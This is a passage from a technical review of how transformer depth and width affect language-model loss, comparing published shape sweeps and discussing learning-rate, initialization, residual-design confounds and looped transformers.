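| 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.86 billion | **2.298** |
| 7B | 64 | 2,816 | 6.38 billion | 2.417 |

The title's claim holds only for the lower rows of each group. At 1 billion parameters, the widest model did worse than the 24-layer model and even the 48-layer model, despite having more parameters than either. At 3 billion, the loss fell from 16 layers to 24 to 40, and only the 56- and 72-layer models did worse. At 7 billion, the sweep included only two shapes, so it doesn't show whether 20 or 45 layers would have beaten 32.

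In the table, too much depth hurts performance more than too little, at least over the range tested. By the Kaplan power law, the 80-layer model performs like a model half the size of the best one, while the 12-layer model's deficit of 0.026 nats is equivalent to having about 13% fewer parameters. The 64-layer model in the largest group is 7% smaller than the model it is compared with, but that would account for only about 0.013 of the 0.119-nat gap.

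Fahim and Karim also propose a critical depth of 2.43·ln(d) layers and advise designers never to go much beyond it, but all three of their winning models do. The limit is about 18 layers for the 24-layer model, 19 for the 40-layer model and 20 for the 32-layer model. The 40-layer model, the best at 3 billion parameters, is about twice as deep as its limit.

Fahim and Karim use the logarithm in place of a formula that fits their own measurements much better. They measured how quickly gradients fade and found that the distance gradients travel grows as 2.06·d^0.44 (R² = 0.98, against 0.60 for a logarithm). Their appendix defines the critical depth as essentially this distance. At d = 12,288, the width of GPT-3, this formula gives a limit of about 130 layers, while the logarithm gives 23. GPT-3 has 96. By the better-fitting formula, none of the three large models they call over-deep (GPT-3,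 Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 3 70B) exceeds the limit. This doesn't show that those models have the right depth, since the same formula would allow 32 layers at d = 512, where loss in Fahim and Karim's small sweep was lowest at 16.

Their other main result is that width should grow 2.8 times as fast as depth as compute increases. The derivation assumes that a model stays below the critical depth, so the loss they minimize depends only on L·d². All shapes with the same L·d² then have the same loss, so minimizing the loss can't determine which shape is best. The formula they print for the depth exponent also gives 0.28 with the constants they quote, not the 0.12 they report.

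They emphasize a comparison in which a 24-layer model with d = 512 did slightly worse than a 16-layer model of the same width (3.468 against 3.435). The small sweep contains better evidence for their side. It has four pairs of models with exactly equal layer parameters, and in each pair one model has four times the depth and half the width of the other.

| Layer parameters | Wide model (loss) | Deep model (loss) |
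|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 2 layers, d = 512 (3.945) | 8 layers, d = 256 (4.039) |
| 12.6 million | 4 layers, d = 512 (3.793) | 16 layers, d = 256 (3.929) |
| 25.2 million | 2 layers, d = 1,024 (3.542) | 8 layers, d = 512 (3.543) |
| 100.7 million | 8 layers, d = 1,024 (3.406) | 32 layers, d = 512 (3.441) |

The wider model won three of these comparisons and tied one. But the wide models have twice as many embedding parameters, and at this size embeddings are a large part of the total. Matching on total parameters reverses the result. The 24-layer model with d = 512 has 127 million parameters and beats the 2-layer model with d = 1,024, which has 129 million, by 0.074 nats. For models this small, the outcome of a sweep depends mostly on whether embeddings are counted.

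#### How far each shape was tuned

Fahim and Karim used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for every shape. They report a sweep of the rate only at 16 layers, where 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0006 gave losses of 3.11, 3.05 and 3.15. Cutting the rate to a third raised the loss by 0.06 nats, and doubling it raised the loss by 0.10. These changes are not much smaller than the 0.12 to 0.16 that separates their best shapes from their deepest. If the best rate for 72 layers is different from the best rate for 16, part of that gap comes from the learning rate rather than from depth.

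The usual remedy is to sweep the learning rate for each model, which matters even when only size varies. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) found that the best learning rate for their 12-million-parameter models was four times that for their 1-billion-parameter models. Using one rate for all sizes greatly changed the fitted laws.

Fahim and Karim used one random seed for every run and argue that the remaining differences must come from architecture. The shared seed gives every model the same data order, but models of different widths still start from different weights, so each loss depends partly on one random initialization. Their standard errors, 0.006 to 0.011 nats, measure how much the loss fluctuated over the last tenth of a single run, not how much it would vary across seeds. They report training loss, which they consider an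 unbiased substitute for validation loss because no model saw any text twice.

Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. A second table in the appendix lists the same losses with different widths. It gives the 12-layer model a width of 4,096, which by the paper's formula would make it a 2.8-billion-parameter model, so the table above uses the widths from the first. One of those is also doubtful, because the 56-layer model's parameter count fits d = 2,048 better than 2,176. For the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter run, the logged steps multiplied by the stated batch size come to 17.6 billion tokens, but the quoted compute implies about 143 billion. These totals are roughly 3 and 20 tokens per parameter, and the best shape after 3 may not be the best after 20.

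At both 1 and 3 billion parameters, the losses still form a smooth curve with a minimum, which errors in the write-up are unlikely to produce. The losses are believable as measurements of one recipe with a standard residual design. Fahim and Karim themselves expect that techniques for stabilizing deep models would raise the critical depth. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of trading width for depth changed sign between residual designs, so applying these optima to models built differently is risky.

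### What laboratories publish about their own shapes

Companies choose shapes for models that cost far more than any of these sweeps, so their reasons would be informative, but they seldom publish the runs behind those choices. McLeish and colleagues plotted industry models by depth and width and found that most lay near a single line. Many teams may have found the same optimum, or they may have copied one another. Tay and colleagues point out that T5's standard sizes came from BERT, an earlier Google model, and that nobody had rethought them since.

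Li and colleagues' report on Bilibili's Index-1.9B is unusual in that it names the experiment that led them to choose 36 layers. However, they based the choice on that one comparison, and the model they built is nearly twice the size of the models they tested. Google's report on Gemma 2 states that a deeper 9-billion-parameter model slightly beat a wider one, but it gives few details of the experiment.

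The developers of Falcon-H1, a family of models that combine attention with another kind of sequence layer, report that a deeper 1.5-billion-parameter model can match or outperform models of 3 and 7 billion, according to McLeish and colleagues. This is weak evidence for depth, because models from different families also differ in their training data and recipes. The effect of 7% instruction data on Index's MMLU score shows how much training data alone can change a benchmark result.

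*Don't Pay Attention* (2025) compares shapes of Avey, a language model without the transformer's attention, at fixed parameter counts. In the small version, 20 layers with d = 768 beat both 40 narrower layers and 11 wider ones. In the medium and large versions, the widest shapes, with 24 and 30 layers, tended to do worse than shapes with 48 to 90 layers. An intermediate optimal depth is evidently not specific to models that use attention.

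### The studies side by side

The smallest sweep in the table below has the finest grid. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 152 shapes at 12 sizes between 0.3 and 50 million parameters, matching parameter counts at each size to within 0.5%.

| Study | Size | Shapes compared | Best shape | Gap | Seeds | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | about 1.5 billion, without embeddings | 6 to 207 layers | little preference | 6 layers within 3% of 48 | run-to-run variation of about 0.05 nats | rate depends on size only |
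| Tay and colleagues, closest pair | 193 and 223 million | 24 + 24 and 12 + 12 layers | deeper after fine-tuning, shallower in pretraining | 0.8 points; 0.03 nats | one result per model | standard T5 recipe |
| McLeish and colleagues, trio | about 1 billion | 8, 18 and 36 layers | 36 layers | chart only | no repeats described | one rule for all shapes, checked at half rate; widest models patched |
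| Li and colleagues (Index) | 1.01 billion, without embeddings | 9 and 36 layers | 36 layers | chart only | one pair of runs | none described per shape |
| Fahim and Karim | about 1 billion | 12 to 80 layers | 24 layers | 0.018 nats ahead of 48 | one | one rate for all |
| Fahim and Karim | about 3 billion | 16 to 72 layers | 40 layers | 0.015 nats ahead of 24 | one | one rate for all |
| Fahim and Karim | 6.4 and 6.9 billion | 32 and 64 layers | 32 layers | 0.119 nats | one | one rate for all |
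| Sun and colleagues | 0.3 to 50 million | 152 in total | 6 layers at the smallest size, 40 at the largest | differs by size | 254 runs for 152 shapes | one recipe for all |

Several of these disagreements are only apparent. The Gemstones and Index comparisons stop at 36 layers, so they can't detect a penalty beyond that depth. The penalty that Fahim and Karim emphasize begins somewhere after 24 layers at 1 billion parameters, and even at 48 layers it is only 0.018 nats. In all three studies, the shallowest model, with 8, 9 or 12 layers, did worse than one with 24 or 36.

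### Is there one curve?

If the best depth grew with size in a regular way, a designer could look it up. Sun and colleagues tried to fit such a curve. In their sweep the depth with the lowest validation loss was 6 layers at 0.3 million parameters, 20 at 10 million, 24 at 15 and 20 million, 32 at 30 million and 40 at 50 million, with some reversals among the small sizes. Their fit is

best depth = 5.3 · (P / 10⁶)^0.46,

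where P is the number of parameters, and the matching width grows as P^0.27. On this account, depth should grow faster than width, the opposite of what Fahim and Karim recommend.

The fit by Levine and colleagues, ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555·L, gives a second prediction. Solving it together with 12·L·d² = N gives the predicted best depth for any number N of layer parameters. The last column lists the best depth among the models trained in these sweeps.

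| Layer parameters | Levine fit | Sun fit | Lowest loss among trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11 | 15 | 20 (Sun) |
| 50 million | 20 | 32 | 40 (Sun) |
| 85 million | 23 | 41 | 12 (Petty) |
| 0.92 billion | 40 | 122 | 24 (Fahim and Karim) |
| 2.8 billion | 48 | 204 | 40 (Fahim and Karim) |

No single curve passes through these points. One sweep found 40 layers best at 50 million parameters, and another found 40 layers best at 2.8 billion. The curve fitted by Sun and colleagues fails badly at a billion parameters, far outside its range, and they say they offer no training rule for large-scale pretraining. Even within its range, the curve predicts fewer layers than the best trained model had at every size listed above, and it is a poor tool for choosing a shape. When they held out one size at a time, a simpler model that treats depth and width as separate factors picked shapes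 that missed the best by 0.0016 nats on average, compared with 0.0060 for the curve.

The small vocabulary is a likely reason for the deep optima. These models take single bytes as input, with only 256 possible tokens, so the limit that Wies and colleagues say vocabulary size places on useful width probably applies. A 50-million-parameter model with 40 layers has d of about 320 if d_ff = 4d, and a shallower one would be wider still. Width beyond 256 may have been nearly useless, leaving more layers as the only good use of additional parameters. The attention heads also had only four dimensions each, compared with 64 or 128 in most of the larger models.

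Within one training recipe, the best depth tends to rise with model size. This holds in Petty's three families, broadly in the Sun sweep, and between Fahim and Karim's 1B and 3B groups. A parabola in log depth through Fahim and Karim's three points around each minimum puts the optimum at about 26 layers for 1 billion parameters and 33 for 3 billion. Between these two sizes, the best depth grows roughly as the 0.2 power of size, more slowly than the 0.46 power in the Sun fit or the one-third power that keeps the ratio of width to depth constant. Two sizes are too few to determine the exponent, and the 7B group can't provide a third optimum because it has only two shapes.

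Depth makes little difference near the optimum. In the 1B group, every depth from 12 to 48 layers came within 0.026 nats of the best, and in the 3B group, every depth from 16 to 40 layers came within 0.034. Both spreads are smaller than the run-to-run variation that Kaplan and colleagues reported, so a second seed could move the best depth to an adjacent row.

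## Learning rate, initialization and residual design as confounds

Even with matched parameter counts, a comparison is unfair if the training recipe, such as the single learning rate in Fahim and Karim's sweep, suits some combinations of depth and width better than others.

A badly chosen learning rate can raise loss by more than the gaps these comparisons are meant to detect. Ouyang and colleagues trained a standard 20-layer transformer with 191 million parameters at four peak rates. The best rate, 0.001, gave a validation loss of 2.623, and half that rate gave 2.667. The 0.043-nat difference is larger than the whole spread between 12 and 48 layers in Fahim and Karim's 1B group.

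### Why the best settings change with width

Each output of a d × d weight matrix is a sum of d products. Before training, the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and the sum grows only like √d. A training step moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so the d small changes add up and the output changes in proportion to d. Most of the models here train with Adam or AdamW, which rescale the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the width therefore doubles the effect of a step, and at some width training becomes unstable.

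*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) turns this argument into the maximal update parameterization (µP), a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights, the learning rates and a few multipliers as a model's size changes. Under µP, the variance of the initial weights inside the layers and their Adam learning rate both shrink as 1/d. The output head's scores also shrink with d, and attention divides its scores by the key size instead of its square root.

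Yang, Hu and colleagues first showed the problem on small image classifiers with the default rules, called the standard parameterization. Between widths of 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten, and the widest network performed very badly at the narrowest network's best rate. Under µP, one rate was best at every width. In transformers with d = 8,192, the default rules did worse than µP even after the learning rate was tuned, because the embeddings, the layers and the output head need different rates at that width.

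In the running example, going from d = 768 to the width-matched control's d = 1,088 lowers the µP learning rate inside the layers by a modest 29%. A one-layer control of the same size would have d ≈ 2,660 and need a rate 71% lower than at d = 768.

### Why depth needs its own correction

A similar argument applies to layers. Before training, the updates from different layers are unrelated, and their sum grows like √L. After a training step, the changes in the layers push the output in similar directions, so the total change grows like L. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, correct for this by shrinking what each layer adds:

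new vector = old vector + (layer output) / L^α.

With α = 1, each of the L aligned changes is multiplied by 1/L, so their total no longer depends on depth. With α = 0.5, the total still grows as √L, and the learning rate has to fall by a factor of √L to compensate. If α is below 0.5, the vector grows without limit as layers are added, even before training starts.

Dey and colleagues call the version with α = 1 CompleteP. The table gives the rules. W is the model's width divided by the width of a small base model on which the experimenter tuned the settings, and D is the same ratio for depth. Weight decay pulls weights toward zero at each step, and ε is a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its update.

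| Setting | Standard | µP | α = 0.5 | CompleteP (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of initial weights in the layers | σ² | σ²/W | σ²/W | σ²/W |
| Learning rate for those weights | η | η/W | η/(W·√D) | η/W |
| Multiplier on each attention and feed-forward output | 1 | 1 | 1/√D | 1/D |
| Weight decay on those weights | λ | λ·W | λ·W | λ·W |
| Multiplier on the output head's scores | 1 | 1/W | 1/W | 1/W |
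| Adam's ε in the layers | ε | ε/W | ε/(W·√D) | ε/(W·D) |

The argument for α = 1 over α = 0.5 concerns layers where one training step changes two matrices in a row, as in a feed-forward network. The resulting change in output includes a term for each matrix's change and a term in which the two changes multiply. With α = 0.5, this product term shrinks relative to the others as 1/√L, so as depth grows, each layer's response to its own weights becomes closer to linear, which Dey and colleagues call lazy. With α = 1, the relative size of the terms doesn't depend on depth, so they expect settings tuned on a shallow model to carry over to deeper ones only when α = 1.

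In the running example, α = 0.5 gives the 12-layer model and its widened 6-layer control learning rates within 0.2% of each other, as does the rule that McLeish and colleagues use. CompleteP gives the 12-layer model a learning rate 42% higher than the control's and a multiplier on its layers' outputs half as large. Using the same rate for both models therefore assumes an answer to an open question about depth.

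### What CompleteP changed in a shape sweep

Dey and colleagues tuned a model with 2 layers and d = 256, then reused its settings at depths up to 128 layers. The best learning rate and initial weight scale stayed the same across depths only with CompleteP. With the other scaling rules, deeper models did not improve consistently without retuning. These were short runs of 300 million tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, the usual budget for compute-efficient training, the loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate, though CompleteP still performed best.

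They then asked again which shape was best at 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion layer parameters, testing 7 to 10 shapes per size. The table compares the best shape with the deepest one. The results for the two smaller sizes come from longer runs, with 200 tokens per parameter.

| Layer parameters | Layers | d | Loss with µP | Loss with α = 0.5 | Loss with CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
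| 50 million | 16 | 512 | 2.867 | 2.874 | 2.859 |
| 50 million | 63 | 256 | 2.973 | 2.998 | 2.950 |
| 300 million | 24 | 1,024 | 2.451 | 2.455 | 2.443 |
| 300 million | 125 | 448 | 2.537 | 2.534 | 2.497 |
| 1.5 billion | 32 | 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 1.5 billion | 179 | 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the deepest model trailed the best by 0.084 nats under µP and by 0.044 under CompleteP, so about half of the apparent harm from extreme depth came from the recipe. At 50 million parameters, the recipe accounted for only about a seventh. Dey and colleagues equate the gains to training compute savings of 11.8% for the best shape and 34.4% for the deepest. CompleteP also widened the range of acceptable shapes: at 1.5 billion parameters, models stayed within 1% of the best loss up to roughly 96 layers, compared with roughly 44 under µP.

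At each model size, µP and CompleteP had the same best shape, with 16, 24 and 32 layers from the smallest size to the largest. The best depth therefore doubled while the layer parameters grew 30-fold, so it grew at about the 0.2 power of size, the same exponent as in Fahim and Karim's 1B and 3B groups. Dey and colleagues argue that earlier shape studies put deep models at a disadvantage, and their own results support that for very deep models. But those results give no reason to think that the earlier studies would have found a much deeper optimum with a better training recipe.

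The savings also depend on how little tuning the µP models got. All the rules started from settings tuned at 2 layers, and nobody retuned µP at 32 or 179 layers. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a sweep that retuned the learning rate at each depth, using models of 8 to 24 layers whose width grew with depth. The best learning rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24 without a depth correction, but stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with one. At each depth's best rate, the losses were comparable with and without the correction, so in that setting the correction saved tuning but did not produce better models.

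In the same sweep, too high a learning rate hurt deep models more. Increasing it from the best value to 0.020 raised the loss by 0.023 nats at 8 layers and 0.098 at 20.

Researchers disagree about whether α has to be 1. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) used three seeds per setting and found that the best learning rate carried over across depth with both α = 0.5 and α = 1. The largest model had a slightly lower loss with α = 0.5. They also found that the code released with CompleteP used one ε for all weights, contrary to CompleteP's own rules. Dey and colleagues have since corrected the code and their table. By contrast, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that the α = 1 rules carried over approximately and the α = 0.5 rules failed with a mix of AdamW and Muon,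 a newer optimizer that normalizes the update to a whole weight matrix.

How the best learning rate changes with depth also depends on the optimizer. In *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026), the best learning rate with Muon was nearly the same for models with d = 256 and 2 to 128 layers. With Adam, the best rate fell by a factor of two and training became less stable at large depth.

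### Initialization can reverse a ranking

Initialization can matter as much as the learning rate, though it gets less attention. Ouyang and colleagues compared the standard transformer with a plain looped transformer that ran the same number of layers but stored only 40% as many layer parameters. They tried three common initialization schemes and kept the learning rates unchanged. The losses below are for 20-layer models at the 191M scale.

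| Initial weights | Standard | Plain loop |
|---|---|---|
| Same small random scale everywhere | 2.623 | 2.680 |
| GPT-2 scheme, smaller weights in deeper models | 2.642 | 2.698 |
| PyTorch defaults | 2.715 | 2.664 |

The standard model's loss was 0.057 and 0.056 nats lower than the other model's with the first two schemes, and 0.050 higher with the third. Changing only the scheme moved the standard model's loss by 0.091. Some of that difference might disappear if each scheme had its own learning rate. At the 374M scale and 24 layers, the standard model's loss varied by only 0.010 across the three schemes.

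### Dilution in deep stacks

Even in a well-tuned deep model, residual connections dilute each layer's contribution. In a 64-layer model, the final residual vector is the sum of the input embedding and 64 layer outputs. The vector grows with each addition, so any single layer's output becomes a smaller part of it. Because each layer normalizes the vector before using it, early contributions are scaled down by the time later layers read them, and a late layer must produce a large output to change the vector much.

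*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that in a trained model with 27 layers and 48 billion parameters, the size of the layers' outputs rose with depth, and gradients were far larger in the earliest layers than elsewhere. Fahim and Karim describe the opposite gradient pattern, with gradients fading before they reach the early layers. The models differ in so many ways that both measurements may be right. Gradient size is also a weak guide to how fast a layer learns, since Adam and Muon both normalize it.

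CompleteP only partly helps with this. Its 1/D multiplier keeps the running vector from growing with depth, but each layer's output still gets the same weight, so a late layer can't pick out one early result.

The Kimi Team replaces the residual sum with a weighted average. Before each attention or feed-forward step, the model scores all earlier outputs against a learned vector and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. A version that uses fewer resources divides the layers into about eight groups, sums the outputs within each group, and takes a weighted average of those sums. According to the fitted scaling curves, this version matched a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute.

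### The Loopback depth sweep

In one of the more careful recent sweeps of depth in standard transformers, Ouyang and colleagues varied depth from 16 to 64 layers at each of two model sizes. They adjusted width to keep total parameters within 5% of the 24-layer model and used the same training tokens for every shape.

| Layers | d (374M) | Layer parameters | Loss | d (778M) | Layer parameters | Loss |
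|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,216 | 288.9 million | 2.4218 | 1,856 | 676.7 million | 2.2604 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 308.3 million | **2.4198** | 1,536 | 679.6 million | **2.2441** |
| 32 | 896 | 323.0 million | 2.4395 | 1,344 | 693.7 million | 2.2471 |
| 48 | 768 | 339.8 million | 2.4544 | 1,088 | 708.7 million | 2.2644 |
| 64 | 640 | 325.1 million | 2.4958 | 960 | 707.9 million | 2.2788 |

The 24-layer model had the lowest loss at both sizes. The 64-layer model's loss was higher by 0.076 nats at 374M parameters and by 0.035 at 778M. The way the models were matched can't explain this, because matching on total parameters left the 64-layer models with 4% to 5% more parameters in their layers, which by the Kaplan power law should have lowered their loss by a little under 0.01. At the smaller size, the 24-layer model beat the 16-layer model by only 0.002, which is probably noise, since rerunning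 the 24-layer model with another seed changed its loss by 0.006.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well their learning rates suited different depths. At 374M, they chose 0.002 for the standard model over 0.001 and 0.0015, then used it at every depth. At 48 and 64 layers, it did better than 0.001 and 0.003, and 0.003 made training diverge at 48 layers. At 778M, they used 0.001, then reran four depths at 0.0015. The higher rate lowered the loss by 0.0045 at 16 layers, 0.0020 at 24 and 0.0010 at 32, but raised it by 0.0076 at 48. The 24-layer model was the best at both rates.

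The higher learning rate helps steadily less as depth increases and then hurts, which suggests that the deepest models needed a lower rate. No run in the 778M sweep used a rate below 0.001, where a 64-layer model might have done better.

The 374M check has a different weakness, because it used only a quarter of the full token budget. By the rule of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, training four times as long at the same batch size calls for half the learning rate. The rate of 0.002 may therefore have been too high for the full runs at every depth, and too high a rate tends to hurt deep models more. This could partly explain why the penalty for 64 layers was twice as large at 374M as at 778M, though the difference in size could also explain it. 24 layers still seem to beat 64, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

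The checks also cover initialization only partly. The sweep drew the initial weights at the same scale for every shape, and Ouyang and colleagues tried other schemes only at 20 and 24 layers.

### Changing only the residual rule

The same sweep includes, at every depth, eight kinds of looped transformer that differ in how they combine the layers' outputs. They store 56% to 58% of the standard model's layer parameters. For some of them, the table gives the best depth and the extra loss at 64 layers. Hyper-Connections carry several running vectors in parallel, with learned mixing between them. Loopback keeps the loop's input at a weight of one, divides the weight of earlier updates by four after each pass, and adjusts the weights with learned attention.

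| Model | Best depth, 374M | Extra loss at 64 | Best depth, 778M | Extra loss at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, not looped | 24 | 0.076 | 24 | 0.035 |
| Looped, plain addition | 32 | 0.032 | 24 | 0.010 |
| Looped, constrained Hyper-Connections | 24 | 0.027 | 24 | 0.006 |
| Looped, attention residuals | 24 | 0.035 | 32 | 0.005 |
| Looped, Loopback | 24 | 0.025 | 48 | 0.011 |

Ouyang and colleagues emphasize that Loopback's best depth moved from 24 to 48 layers as the model grew. At 778M, however, its losses at 24, 32 and 48 layers lie within 0.002 nats of one another, so the choice of 48 as the best depth is nearly arbitrary. The penalty for going to 64 layers is a better measure, and it is far smaller for every looped model than for the standard one. But most of that difference also appears with plain addition, so the residual rule can't be its main cause. The main cause is something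 about looping, perhaps the smaller number of stored weights.

Ouyang and colleagues also ablated Loopback at 20 and 24 layers. Removing the decay raised the loss by 0.043 and 0.034 nats, respectively, while removing the learned attention raised it by only 0.003 at both depths. In these models, limiting the total weight of the accumulated updates mattered much more than choosing among them. Looped models may gain more from this limit than ordinary ones, since repeated layers tend to add similar updates to the residual stream.

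The Kimi Team ran a shape sweep without looping, holding training compute and active parameters (about 230 million) fixed. They trained 25 shapes with each residual rule, varying the ratios of width to depth and of attention heads to depth. With standard residuals, the lowest loss was 1.847, at a width 60 times the depth. With attention residuals, it was 1.802, at a width 45 times the depth. By the L·d² rule, the best shape with attention residuals has about a fifth more layers.

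*Attention Residuals* presents this shift as a sign that the new rule makes better use of depth, but the evidence is weak. The shift appears only at the smallest number of heads. At the other four, the standard model was again best at a ratio of 60, and the model with attention residuals was best at 60 or 75, which is as wide or wider. The new rule also did not reduce the penalty for very deep shapes. At a ratio of 30 and the smallest number of heads, the loss was 0.014 above the optimum with attention residuals and 0.010 above it with standard ones. The more reliable result is that the new rule lowered the loss in all 25 shapes, by 0.019 to 0.063 nats.

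The clearest case of a residual rule changing the conclusion about depth is still the reversal Wang and colleagues found between standard residuals and two newer designs. Together with the two sweeps here, it suggests that how much a given rule helps depth depends on details nobody has identified yet.

### Layers of different widths

All of these comparisons use the same width for every layer in a model. *Variable-Width Transformers* instead uses models that are wide at both ends and narrow in the middle. The width shrinks by a constant factor per layer until it reaches 0.3 times the ordinary width three quarters of the way up, and then grows again. A narrow layer reads and writes only part of the running vector, and the rest bypasses it unchanged.

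| Size | Layers | Loss, constant width | Loss, variable width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 16 | 3.452 | 3.430 |
| 500 million | 24 | 3.138 | 3.099 |
| 1 billion | 32 | 2.926 | 2.890 |
| 2 billion | 40 | 2.751 | 2.726 |

The two models in each pair have the same depth and parameter count. The variable-width models need about 3% fewer operations and a 10% to 11% smaller key-value cache. Their width profile was chosen through a search at the three smaller sizes, which gave them more tries than the constant-width baseline. The 2-billion-parameter models are a fairer test because the profile was already fixed, and the gain there is still 0.025 nats. All models used µP with a single learning rate, which is reasonable here because µP corrects for width and the paired models have equal depth.

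Residual design also affects the comparison. At 500 million parameters, the variable-width model beat the baseline by 0.039 nats when wider layers took the bypassed values unchanged from earlier layers, but trailed it by 0.012 nats when a learned matrix produced those values instead.

These gains are as large as many of the gaps between depths in the sweeps above. A constant-width 12-layer model and a constant-width 6-layer model may fall short of the best model of their depth and size by different amounts. Nobody has yet run a depth sweep in which each depth gets its own width profile.

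### What to tune for each model

Before crediting a gap to depth, an experimenter should tune the learning rate separately for each shape, with the same number of trials. The best rate should lie inside the range tried and not at its edge, as the 374M choice did. Short runs can rule out bad rates, but the final check needs the full number of tokens. The experimenter should also adjust weight decay when the learning rate changes. Dey and colleagues keep the product of learning rate, weight decay and number of steps constant, which avoids a second search.

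A parameterization such as CompleteP reduces the learning-rate tuning needed for each model shape but doesn't eliminate it. Given the disagreement over α, it is safest to use the rules to pick a starting rate for each shape, then test one rate above it and one below. The scale of the initial weights should be tested similarly, at least for the deepest and widest models.

Experimenters with little compute can tune only the shallow control and give the deep model the same settings. If the deep model still performs better, the settings can't be the reason. If it performs worse, the result is hard to interpret because the settings may not suit it. The Kimi Team used this approach to compare residual rules, with settings chosen for the standard model, so the advantage it reports for attention residuals is probably an underestimate.

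Residual design is a harder confound to remove by tuning, because no single residual rule is neutral between deep and shallow models. A study that uses only standard residuals can support claims about depth only for models with standard residuals. A broader claim would require repeating the comparison with at least one other rule and retuning the learning rate for it. Ouyang and colleagues' best learning rate for their looped models at 191M was three times the best rate for the standard model.

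## Reusing layers to add depth without parameters

The opposite of the width-matched control is a looped transformer, which runs a shallow model's layers again to make it deeper without changing its parameter count.

### How a looped transformer runs

In Ouyang and colleagues' layout, a token's vector passes once through a few opening layers, then a set number of times through a middle stack. On each repeat, the output of the stack's last layer goes back into its first. The vector then goes through a few closing layers to the output head.

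Their smallest model has two opening layers, a middle stack of four layers that runs four times, and two closing layers. It stores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers but applies 2 + 4·4 + 2 = 20, which is its executed depth. The parameter count depends on the stored layers, while the numbers of operations and sequential steps depend on the executed depth.

The first layer of the middle stack runs 3rd, 7th, 11th and 15th in the sequence of layers. Its weights are the same each time, but its input vector has changed, so it computes a different update. Reusing layers suits tasks that apply the same operation to a new input at each step, as in the doubling method for letter chains. It is less suitable when each step needs a different operation, because the shared weights have to store all of them.

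Looping avoids two problems of the widened control. The shallow and looped models have the same width d, so their embeddings are the same size and their parameter counts match whether or not embeddings are included. The looped model also gains depth without narrowing its vectors. But with 20 layer applications instead of 8, it computes 240 attention patterns instead of 96, and its key-value cache is 2.5 times as large.

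### Eight stored layers, twenty applications

In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues report an equal-storage comparison at d = 768. All the models trained on the same 3.8 billion tokens. The cells give validation loss.

| Layer parameters | Executed depth 8 | Executed depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 56.6 million | 2.7376 | 2.6802 (looped) |
| 141.6 million | not trained | 2.6234 |

The 20-layer model with distinct weights beats the 8-layer model by 0.114 nats. Looping layers achieves half of that gain (0.057 nats) without storing any extra weights. The other half requires separate weights for each of the 20 layer applications.

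The share would differ slightly with other seeds. A second run gave losses of 2.6815 for the looped model and 2.6144 for the 20-layer model, which makes the share 46% if the 8-layer loss is unchanged.

The learning rate is a bigger worry. The looped models trained at a peak rate of 0.003 and the standard ones at 0.001, a rate chosen on the 20-layer model. The 8-layer run followed the same protocol, and the paper describes no separate learning-rate search for it. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that looped models need smaller rates than ordinary models with the same number of parameters. If that held here, the 8-layer model would need a rate above 0.003, and 0.001 would be far too low. If a better rate lowered its loss by, say, 0.02 nats, looping would account for 40% of the gap.

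Looped models may need their own settings because, according to *Loop-μP* (2026), the updates from repeated uses of one block point in similar directions, so the running vector grows in proportion to the number of passes. Initialization also matters and, as noted earlier, can reverse the ranking of the looped and 20-layer models.

The table's empty cell is for the width-matched control, which would have 8 layers, d = 1,216 and about 144 million layer parameters. Ouyang and colleagues did not train this model, and their depth sweep starts at 16 layers. The table therefore shows what repetition adds at a small size but not what depth adds at the larger one.

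The Kaplan power law can't replace the missing run. It predicts that 2.5 times the parameters would lower the 8-layer model's loss by about 0.18 nats, but the 20-layer model's loss was only 0.114 nats lower. The law describes models trained to near convergence, and 3.8 billion tokens is a short run.

A better residual rule closes the rest of the gap. With Loopback's rule, the looped model reached 2.6187 nats and roughly tied the 20-layer model, differing by −0.005, +0.001 and −0.006 nats over three seeds. However, the 20-layer model kept ordinary residual connections, so this comparison does not test whether a new rule would improve it too.

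### Sequential tasks with one stored layer

The effect is much larger on tasks that need many steps. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained models with a single layer applied once, a single layer applied repeatedly, and a stack of distinct layers, one for each pass of the loop. The models had to answer directly, except on the arithmetic problems, where they could write out steps. The scores are percentages.

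| Task | Executed depth | One layer, once | One layer, looped | All layers distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 12 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 32-hop letter chains | 6 | 49.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Symbolic arithmetic problems | 8 | 24.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

On these tasks, the extra parameters of the distinct layers improved accuracy very little. Guessing would score 25% on the letter chains, so the single layer had learned something, but it was far from able to follow 32 links.

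### A language model with fewer stored layers

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens, using a 24-layer model with about 1 billion parameters as the reference. The shallower models have the same width as the reference, so this study also lacks a widened shallow model. All columns except perplexity give average accuracy in percent. The variable assignment task requires following short chains such as a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?

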